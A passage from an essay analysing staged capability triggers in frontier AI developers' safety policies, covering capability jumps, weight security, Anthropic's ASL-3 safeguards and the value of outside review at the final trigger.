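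A large jump can also set off every step at once. The first and last triggers in the table are 12.2 points apart, slightly less than the frontier's largest half-year gain. A developer that starts just below the first trigger could reach all three in a single interval and have no time to prepare. More frequent tests after the first step would help only if growth were gradual.

The order of the steps should depend on more than their cost to the developer. Security against theft is expensive, but it should use the wide margin because theft can't be undone. Publishing weights needs an even wider margin, since the developer also has to consider what outsiders might later add to the model.

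Steps that seem easy and reversible may take a lot of work and be hard to undo. Anthropic put a great deal of effort into security preparation, and Karnofsky doubts that all of it went to the right things. Anthropic also reserved the right to switch ASL-3 off, but kept it on while the evidence remained ambiguous. That was probably prudent, but a developer that expects to do the same should consider the burden of keeping a safeguard on for years.

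With staged triggers, a developer may also accept the early steps readily but look for reasons why a model has not reached the last one, which limits sales. Outside review is most useful at that last step. If the first step fires on every new model, as it would have with the data available in July 2024, the developer may as well make the extra tests routine and keep its triggers for the later steps.
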